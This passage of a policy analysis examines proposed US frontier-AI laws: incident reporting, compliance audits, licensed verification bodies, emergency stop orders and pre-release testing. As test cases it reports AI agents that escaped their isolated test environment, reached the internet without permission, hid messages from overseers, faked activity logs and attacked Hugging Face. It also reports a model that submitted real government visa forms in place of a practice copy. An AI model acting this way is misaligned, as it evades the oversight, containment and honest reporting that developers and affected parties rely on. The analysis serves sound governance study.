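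A large developer also could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement would give the developer's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held developer would also have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. The Under Secretary could not refuse a complete statement, so the requirement is registration rather than licensing. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day.

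For other violations of section 4, the maximum fine is $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. California also sets a $1 million maximum but does not multiply it by the number of days. If Birch published its framework 100 days late, it could owe $100 million in federal fines. The maximum daily fine would exceed Birch's revenue of about $820,000 a day, but it would be only about 4% of Cedar's, which is about $27 million a day. The federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in, could also ask a court to order compliance, which would matter more to Cedar than the fine.

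The federal fines, unlike California's, apply to every frontier developer, so Alder would face them if it skipped a transparency report.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test of the 72-hour rule

The bill would require a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a useful test of the bill's definitions, since the sponsors had almost no time to tailor them to it. The bill's text is dated 22 July, one day after OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

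The bill recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, and two clearly don't fit the breach. One is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, but according to OpenAI's summary, the agents obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. The other is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and nobody has reported harm on that scale.

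Whether the deception provision applies is harder to decide. The federal bill keeps California's conditions, including the exception for tests designed to provoke deception. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, not their honesty, so the exception probably doesn't apply. It is debatable whether the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

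Loss of control is the most natural fit. California counts it only if it causes death or bodily injury, but the federal bill has no such condition and no exception for tests. The agents broke out of an environment OpenAI had built to isolate them and attacked another company, which most people would call a loss of control. OpenAI's best reply would be that it could have shut the agents down at any time, and that argument might succeed because the bill doesn't define loss of control. OpenAI could also dispute whether the unreleased research model behind most of the attack had passed the compute threshold, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

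The bill would start the clock when the developer knew enough, and OpenAI learned about the problem in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | Report due if the clock started then |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | About 29 May |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test | 30 June |
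| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server | 8 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity and investigated | 22 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach | 23 July |

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and told law enforcement, without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day but took four more days to realize that the agents were its own. The federal duty would fall on OpenAI as the developer, but Hugging Face could have used the confidential channel too.

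The earlier date with the strongest case is 5 July. By then responders had found an unauthorized user and unauthorized programs on the server, and they had known since June that agents had been misusing it. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. That may not help OpenAI much, because the test is what facts the company had learned, and courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs. With a 5 July date, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the breach of Hugging Face began. But OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the reporting duty would not have required it to stop them.

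If the reporting period began on 19 or 20 July, the federal duty would have added little, because OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before either deadline. A report to the government might have contained more detail.

Only California's law was in force that summer. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Even if it had, the state's 15-day limit would have given OpenAI until 20 July if counted from 5 July, or until 4 August if counted from 20 July. New York's 72-hour limit would probably have made no difference, because its definition uses California's wording on loss of control. For this attack, dropping the injury condition matters more than shortening the deadline.

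GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The FRONTIER Act covers the latter fairly well, because its definition of loss of control includes models inside the company and developers must report whether an incident involved internal use. It doesn't cover near misses, so a developer that caught its agents just before they escaped wouldn't have to report it. GovAI also recommends that laws specify which data developers must preserve. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule for incidents, even though an investigator would need reliable logs to learn what the agents did.

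The vague definition could also produce too many reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. If that counts as a loss of control, developers may have to report many minor mishaps, but a definition limited to models that their developers cannot shut down might exclude the Hugging Face attack. The Under Secretary may require more information in reports but has no express power to define "loss of control", so developers and courts would have to interpret it.

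The White House has since acted without a statute. In October, its Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process. An immediate deadline is stricter than 72 hours, but any deadline is of limited use until developers know what counts as an incident.

### The November revision

On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated bill and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build their own successors largely without people.

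The July bill covers that kind of research only indirectly. A developer must produce a transparency report when it makes a model available to outsiders, so a model that stays inside the company and designs its successor would never need one. The quarterly summaries would cover the model's internal use, but they would not be public and would address only catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of a single incident. A company whose researchers gradually stopped understanding how their own models were built might have no incident to report for years.

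A duty to disclose such work would fill a gap, but the drafters need to decide what triggers it. Anthropic revised its own threshold for automated research twice in 2026, and a law that relied on developers' thresholds would let them postpone the duty by changing those thresholds. Congress could instead set its own measure, such as the share of research work that AI systems do without close supervision. Only the developer would have the records to calculate this share, so the audit would have to cover those records, and the law would have to specify the calculation method in advance.

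## Who checks: compliance audits and adequacy assessments

The FRONTIER Act's compliance audits test whether a developer followed its framework, while its adequacy assessments test whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A developer can therefore pass one and fail the other. An independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private body, would carry out the adequacy assessments.

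Suppose Birch, the invented mid-sized developer, writes a framework that requires it to ask each new model ten questions about nerve agents and have its chief executive read the answers before release. If Birch does this every time, an honest auditor would have to report that it complied, even though an honest assessor would fail the framework because ten questions reveal very little and the chief executive doesn't have to act on a bad answer. But Birch would not be assessed under the bill, because it is not a very large developer.

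A strict compliance audit can also record a lapse that would matter little in an adequacy assessment. For example, Anthropic broke a fairly demanding policy when it finished a round of tests three days late.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Developers covered | Large and very large | Very large only |
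| Who checks | Any competent third party | A licensed IVO |
| Frequency | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Payment | May not depend on the result | No express rule in the bill |
| Immunity from lawsuits | None | Broad |

Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the audit to a professor skimming an essay to see whether it answers the question, and the assessment to the professor judging its argument. He supports requiring the assessment, which is harder, only for the biggest companies, as the bill does. That makes sense if assessors are scarce, but it leaves nobody outside the government to judge whether Birch's framework is adequate.

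### Auditing a standard the developer wrote

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) objects that the companies building the models also decide what counts as passing. A compliance audit would not fix this and could make it slightly worse. Under the bill, breaking a promise in a framework could cost a company $1 million a day, and the auditor's job is to find broken promises. A cautious lawyer would therefore remove any promise the company might not keep. Google DeepMind's policy of involving outsiders "where required or appropriate" is worded so loosely that it would be almost impossible to break.

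The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could prevent some of this, and rule out Birch's ten questions, by setting demanding minimum requirements for frameworks. But the bill only requires the auditor to report on whether the developer complies with its framework, not on whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Someone in the Under Secretary's office would have to read each framework and decide. This is manageable because there are so few large developers, and Congress could make it easier by requiring the auditor's report to cover that question too.

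Minimum requirements also work better for some matters than others. It is easy to require developers to test a model before release, but much harder to write a general rule for how demanding the tests must be, because that depends on the model and changes as models improve.

### The yearly audit

A large developer would have to hire its first auditor by the day its framework is due, so the auditor could start work before the developer has had any time to follow the framework. The bill sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the audit.

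The auditor doesn't need a license, but it must have shown that it can do the work, including by having employed or contracted with people who understand frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must provide the records, systems and staff that the auditor reasonably needs, along with unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read sensitive files on its premises, which is reasonable when the files describe how to defeat the model's safeguards.

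The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls. The assessment of internal controls may be the most useful part, because an auditor who interviews staff could find out whether the person in charge of the framework can actually delay a launch, which readers can't learn from a system card. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

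An auditor depends heavily on what people wrote down. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The bill requires developers to keep the audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years, but it has no general rule on recording safety decisions as people make them. If Birch's executives approved a release by phone, the auditor would have to rely on their memories. The Under Secretary could probably fix this, since the framework rules must address internal governance.

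### How an IVO would work

To get a license, an applicant submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan covers the applicant's tests and methods, how it will prescribe fixes and check them, how it will keep up with the technology, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the bill's standard. The IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists but remains responsible for all of it.

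Cedar, the hypothetical very large developer, would choose an IVO and give it access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The IVO would also examine how Cedar uses models internally. If Cedar restricted access in any important way, the IVO would have to describe the restriction in its report.

The IVO decides how often to report, with six months as the longest interval. It sends each report to Cedar and the Under Secretary simultaneously, so Cedar gets no chance to soften a finished report before the government sees it. If Cedar received a report on 1 March, the following dates would apply:

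- by 15 March, Cedar tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended fixes;
- within seven days of getting that reply, and so by 22 March at the latest, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate;
- by 31 March, Cedar sends the Under Secretary its framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

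If an official thinks Cedar has redacted too much, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review the redactions, but compliance audits have no such procedure.

AI systems can change a lot in six months, so the bill provides for reports in between. If an IVO concludes that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident. If the IVO determines that a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order. Both deadlines run from the IVO's own determination, so an IVO that suspects a serious problem but keeps asking for more data has not yet missed them.

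This process is weakest after a bad report. The House bill penalizes a very large developer that doesn't hire an IVO, blocks its access, misses a reporting deadline or lies in its response. It does not expressly penalize one that fails the assessment or declines to make the recommended fixes. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which could close this gap. Without those rules, Cedar could honestly reply that it disagrees with its IVO, publish the criticism and continue without making the fixes. Publicity would put some pressure on it, especially if large customers or investors read the report, but a developer with the best model on the market could probably withstand that pressure.

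### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The IVO's verdict depends on a phrase in the bill's definitions, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. On the simplest reading, a model passes when

B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit over some period, p is the probability of a catastrophe in that period with the safeguards in place, and L is the loss if it happens.

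Suppose Cedar's model brings $20 billion of benefits a year, and the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people. If each life is valued at $10 million, somewhat below the figures federal agencies use to weigh safety rules, the loss is $100 billion. The model then passes as long as the yearly probability of catastrophe is below 20%. Almost nobody would accept a one-in-six yearly chance of 10,000 deaths, but the formula allows it because the model's benefits are so large.

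If the catastrophe is a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the loss is $100 trillion and the highest passing probability falls to 1 in 5,000. That limit is more sensible, but nobody knows how to tell whether a model meets it. One competent expert might estimate the risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. The tests in today's system cards can show that a model knows more virology than most virologists, but not how many people would try to misuse that knowledge, how many would get past the safeguards, or how many of those would succeed in a laboratory. Loss of control is even harder to evaluate than cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that even those capabilities lack agreed methods of evaluation.

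The benefits are no easier to measure. Revenue leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price they pay. The bill also doesn't specify whether to count a model's whole benefit or only its advantage over models already available, which might be small. And "anticipated" benefits can include almost anything. If Cedar claimed a 1% chance that its model would lead to a cure worth $5 trillion, it could add $50 billion to the anticipated benefits, and nobody could disprove the claim in advance.

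Another problem is that the formula compares total expected harm with total benefit. Suppose the yearly probability of the 10,000-death catastrophe is 5%, so the expected loss is $5 billion, well under the $20 billion benefit. A new safeguard costing $50 million would halve the risk and save an expected $2.5 billion. It is worth buying, but the bill directs the IVO to recommend the fixes "necessary to achieve" acceptable mitigation, and on a literal reading this model has already passed. A better test would be whether another available safeguard would reduce the expected harm by more than it costs. An IVO could often apply that test without knowing the exact probability of a catastrophe or putting a price on every benefit.

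The bill's standard still has some merit. A rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would ban every frontier model, and executives already weigh benefits against risks whenever they release one, usually without showing their reasoning. In practice, IVOs would probably skip the calculation and ask whether a developer's safeguards look strong for its model's abilities. That question is reasonable, but IVOs could answer it differently. Although Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO approach, praises the bill for setting one public standard, each IVO proposes its own methods. The same AI model might therefore pass with one IVO and fail with another, and Cedar chooses which to hire. This makes the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments very important.

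### What an IVO stands to gain and lose

The usual objection to private auditors is that the company they audit chooses and pays them. The bill bars a developer from making a compliance auditor's pay depend on the result. It has no such rule for IVOs, which do the more important job, and leaves the matter to conflict-of-interest regulations. This may be an oversight, which the drafters could fix by extending the ban to IVOs.

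Even a flat fee gives the IVO a reason to be lenient, because it wants Cedar to hire it again. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. An IVO with two of them as clients could lose half its income by offending one, and section 5 of the bill doesn't limit a developer's freedom to switch. King argues that competition will reward excellence because no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent. Developers probably do want fast and competent IVOs, but they may also want lenient ones.

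The main counterweight is the bill's requirement that the Under Secretary's rules provide for revoking an IVO's license if models it verified fail to meet the standard. The IVO can keep its license by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer didn't carry it out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to document problems, and perhaps to recommend more fixes than necessary to protect itself.

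Catastrophes are rare, and a model can fall short of the standard for years without anything going wrong. An IVO that expects a visible failure once in fifty years could collect fees for decades before being penalized for leniency. The threat of revocation works much better if the government looks for bad assessments before an accident, by repeating some of the tests itself or ordering a second opinion. The bill allows these checks, but they would need funding.

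Lawsuits would put little pressure on IVOs. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO for losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, except over deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. A plaintiff would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand the IVO's documents until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. If an IVO carelessly or even dishonestly approved a model that then destroyed $10 billion of property, the owners could recover nothing from it, because the exception covers only deaths and serious injuries.

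There is a decent argument for giving IVOs some immunity, because a firm with 50 employees cannot pay for a catastrophe or easily insure against one, and full liability might drive away every careful applicant and leave the reckless ones. But Congress could protect IVOs from ruin without protecting them from nearly all claims. For example, it could let victims of a negligent assessment recover damages up to several years of the fees the IVO earned from that developer. The bill's immunity for IVOs does not extend to the developers they assess.

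AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by underestimating it. That is a better incentive than a renewable contract. But insurers would have to understand the risk first. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they often cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed controls exist, and the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. That evidence mostly concerns businesses that use AI, and an insurer covering Cedar could demand much better access. It would still need people who can test frontier models, so insurance would probably increase the demand for good assessors rather than replace them. Insurers also could not pay for the largest disasters, such as a pandemic that killed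 millions.

### Private assessors or government ones

Supporters of IVOs argue that private firms can hire better people and change their methods faster than an agency can. King expects former AI company engineers and insurance veterans to start verification firms. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. Congress would not have to write technical tests into a statute, where they would soon be out of date.

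Khan questions the need for a private market in assessments. The federal government uses private assessors to check cloud computing services because there are too many services for officials to check. With about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments directly. Its assessors would not depend on developers for fees, and they could use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that private firms lack. She allows that the work may grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally, which might justify using both government and private assessors.

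Khan's argument about independence is strong, but government assessors would have problems too. The federal testing center has a small budget and no permanent leader, and it may be open to political pressure. It would also have to compete with AI companies for staff, and recruits from those companies might hope to return. A private IVO can pay more and is somewhat better protected from a president who wants a particular answer, although the Under Secretary could threaten its license.

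Even with private assessment, the government needs expert officials. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the Under Secretary's duties, which include writing the licensing rules, granting licenses and reviewing incident reports. To license the people who run biosecurity tests, the office must be able to tell a good test from a bad one. The bill lets the Under Secretary form panels of outside experts, which should help.

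The best compromise might be to keep private assessors but stop developers from choosing them. Khan mentions rotation and independent selection as standard remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary could assign an IVO to Cedar for a few years and pay the IVO from a levy on very large developers. Developers would probably object to giving an assessor they didn't choose access to their systems, but the security rules that protect their secrets could stay the same.

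### Are the assessors ready?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough account of the field, defines four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which reflects the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. The second is its near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organization. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible, and only the fourth would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception by the company.

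Many of the contributors work for organizations that might sell or perform such audits, so they have an interest in the field's growth. This makes their admission that the top two levels are out of reach more believable. Their account also suggests that the bill requires slightly more than anyone can deliver. The access it grants would suit a second-level audit, but the official who signs an IVO's report must certify that it omits no material information, and it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of that without being able to rule out deception. The licensing test is equally ambitious. It requires every part of the applicant's plan to be adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation, and an Under Secretary who applied it literally might license nobody.

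That would matter because the assessment duty starts only after the first license. A very large developer must hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take a client, or within 90 days of becoming very large, whichever is later. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, the licensing rules would be due around the end of that year. If the first license took another six months, Cedar would have until mid-2029 to hire an IVO and might not receive a report until the end of 2029. The one-year period would also begin for every very large developer even if the first IVO had room for only one client, and developers that couldn't find another IVO could face daily fines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

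Compliance audits are closer to ready than adequacy assessments, since much of the work is checking records and interviewing people. But Khan, writing about OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, finds no meaningful pool of firms qualified to audit frontier developers. The blueprint calls for yearly audits, with assessors certified by the federal testing center. In Khan's view, it is written as if the auditing profession already existed, when building one will take years. Illinois' audit duty, which begins in 2028, may create some of the demand for auditors.

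California has started to build a supply of outside evaluators. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills on outside evaluation of AI on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). IVOs may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but their pay may not depend on the result. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described these organizations as "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance.

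California does not require anyone to hire an IVO. The original plan was to offer developers some protection from liability as an incentive, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) explains. The final law says only that a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence. This is a much weaker incentive, but it avoids protecting companies from liability in return for paying for an audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, presents it as the first framework of its kind in the nation in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Connecticut also has a fair claim to being first, since AI Frontiers reports that it had already enacted a pilot program for up to five IVOs.

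The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more generally. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a state register may carry out the AI audits it covers from January 2029. They may not negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing, or take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register. These rules are sensible, and although the profession barely exists now, there should be more audits by 2029.

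Developers may provide some of the missing experience sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, a problem that embedded evaluators could solve. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and could conclude very little. An evaluator who stayed for months could watch safety decisions being made and learn which records an auditor needs. But these promises are voluntary, and an evaluator who has to stay on good terms with the company may find it hard to publish a damaging report unless the terms guarantee in advance both access and the right to publish.

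## Beyond disclosure: approval, emergency orders and a duty of care

Suppose Cedar, the invented very large developer, launches a model and publishes its system card the same morning. Cedar reports in the card that the model crosses Cedar's threshold for helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The classifier meant to block dangerous answers works well in English but often fails in other languages, and Cedar expects the fix to take eight weeks. The card is honest, complete and on time, so Cedar has done everything a pure disclosure law could require. What happens to the model next depends on which of four legal designs applies.

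| Design | What can follow the card | What the card is for |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | Bad publicity, and a fine if Cedar broke its own framework | Informing the public |
| Stop order | An official or a judge halts or restricts the model | Evidence for the order |
| Prior approval | No launch until the government agrees | Part of the application |
| Liability | Lawsuits, usually after someone has been hurt | Evidence of what Cedar knew |

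A law can use more than one of these designs. The FRONTIER Act combines disclosure with stop orders, and senators are negotiating a draft that would combine a duty of care with a power to block models.

### Publicity alone

The laws of California and New York come closest to requiring only disclosure. If Cedar's framework promises to hold back such a model until the classifier works in every major language, launching it earlier breaks that promise, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million. If the framework promises only to keep improving the safeguards, the launch is legal. Under the FRONTIER Act's disclosure rules, a court could also order Cedar to keep its promise, which might take the model off the market, but Cedar can avoid such an order by promising less.

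Publicity might lead hospitals and banks to wait for the fix, and Cedar might hurry it to end the bad press. But for eight weeks, anyone who read the card would also know to ask in another language for help with a weapon. Cedar could redact that detail, but then its customers wouldn't know about the weakness either.

At least one bill in Congress has relied mainly on disclosure. In December 2023, Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo, both Democrats, introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have had the Federal Trade Commission write rules on what developers must disclose about their training data and their models' limits. The bill focused more on copyright and bias than on weapons, and it died in committee.

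Beyer now supports a stronger bill, the SAFE AI Act, which he outlined on 19 November 2026 with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, backed by civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The proposal therefore belongs with the stop-order bills, although the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

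### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. To do so, the Secretary must find that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and give the facts and reasons in writing. An order can be narrow, such as one that bars Cedar's model from answering biology questions in the languages where the classifier fails. The order would have to state what Cedar must do to get the restriction lifted.

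It is unclear whether Cedar's card would be enough to justify an order. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, the risk is present as soon as the model is on sale, even if an attack is years away. Several models already on the market might also qualify. If "imminent" keeps its ordinary meaning, the Secretary would need some sign that an attack was near, which a test score can't provide. Congress could resolve this by letting the Secretary act whenever a model passes a dangerous threshold without safeguards that meet a federal minimum.

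The finding also leaves out a model's benefits. An IVO would pass a model whose benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the Secretary could still stop it.

The process has two stages. On a preliminary determination, the Secretary can issue a provisional order, which takes effect when Cedar receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary normally has to warn Cedar first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger leaves no time. A final order requires the full finding and lasts 90 days. If Cedar received a provisional order on 1 June, the following dates would apply:

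- by 11 June, Cedar may apply for a hearing;
- within 30 days of the application, and so by 11 July at the latest, the Secretary holds the hearing and decides;
- on 16 July, the provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one;
- a final order issued on 14 July would lapse on 12 October, but the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

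At the hearing, the Secretary must show Cedar the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it, but the Secretary also picks the hearing officer. For an independent decision, Cedar would have to go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and it would have to wait for a final order before bringing any claims other than constitutional ones. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, a standard under which judges generally defer to an agency's technical judgment. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

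If the Secretary never issues a final order, no court can review the provisional order on ordinary grounds. A Secretary with little evidence could therefore block a launch for 45 days and let the order lapse. The bill limits this power by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts and by requiring the Secretary to send each order to four congressional committees within three days. But a 45-day delay matters a great deal in this industry. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei described Anthropic's own six-week delay as "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

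The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. That is ten times the maximum for a disclosure violation and more than a third of Cedar's daily revenue. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Cedar couldn't avoid the order by fine-tuning the model slightly and releasing it again, because an order normally covers modified versions and later models trained largely on the original model's outputs.

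Orders would be much less effective against a model whose weights are already public. They bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. Someone with no ties to the developer who downloaded the weights before the order could continue to use them.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other action taken substantially for that reason. Such a rule might prevent actions like the government's recent export-control restrictions, which required no AI statute. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of the restrictions and restored it on 1 July, a day after the government lifted them, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would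 let Washington block*.

The rule might not prevent a repeat. If officials said they were acting to keep a model away from foreign spies, section 8 would not apply unless the developer persuaded a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The rule would also stop an agency from acting on its own, even when that agency knew more than Commerce about a particular threat.

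### Anthropic's draft and the kill switch bill

Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a judge. Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been circulating the draft in Congress. Neither the Commerce Department nor any other federal agency or officer could suspend a model under the draft, and Commerce would have to ask a judge of the same Washington court to do so, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed the usual limits for deaths, injuries and damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Cedar's model could qualify, but a model that helped someone make nerve agents apparently could not, since chemical weapons are not on the reported list.

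The draft keeps most of the documentation requirements. Business Today lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, whistleblower protections and incident reports to the Commerce Department among the draft's provisions. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to notify the department of an imminent risk, and their reports would presumably form much of the department's evidence in court.

Charlie Bullock, who had praised the FRONTIER Act, called this proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting the government's power, having lost access to its own models for nearly three weeks in June, but it is right that a judge is harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the extra step need not be slow. However, the model would stay in use until Commerce persuaded a judge, who would probably know little about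 virology. A good compromise would let the Secretary stop a model for a week and require a judge's approval to extend the stoppage.

Amodei has since suggested a broader power. His outline for legislation, published on 30 November, would let the government block the training or use of a model whose abilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This describes Cedar's position almost exactly, and the government wouldn't have to show that an attack was near. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls his proposal an early outline, so Anthropic may not put this power into a bill.

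The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would base federal intervention on incidents instead of documents. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

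This bill would probably not affect Cedar's model. Cedar has reported a dangerous ability, which doesn't count as an incident. The bill also covers a system offered to others only if it earned at least $500 million in the previous year, and a new model has earned nothing. Even the Hugging Face attack, disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, might not be covered, because it began in a structured test and the bill counts only incidents that occur outside such tests.

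### Testing and approval before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the government test frontier models before release. Within 90 days of enactment, it would create a testing program at the Department of Energy, which already runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers and does national security research. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* records no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025.

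Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in the program and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. They could not release a model, even as open source, without complying. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gives the penalty as at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act sets the same figure as the maximum for disclosure violations. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

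This system does not set a standard that a model must meet before launch, though people often describe it as an approval system. Cedar would have to submit its model, and the department's testers would try to break the safeguards and write a formal risk report. If they found the same weakness in the classifier, Cedar could apparently still launch, since its duty is to take part in the testing. The tests would still be valuable because they would not depend on Cedar's honesty and could use classified information that no system card can include.

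The senators see the program partly as a way to learn what permanent rules should be. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan, which under the Senate text must cover certification and licensing, among other subjects. The department would also have to develop options for an AI that greatly surpasses humans, possibly including nationalization. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes this as a sign that the senators take superintelligence seriously. MIRI is a research institute that warns of human extinction from such systems. Daniel Ho of Stanford University cautions that testing before release is not enough and should be combined with reports of harm afterwards. The bill has no standing system for those reports, whereas the FRONTIER Act does.

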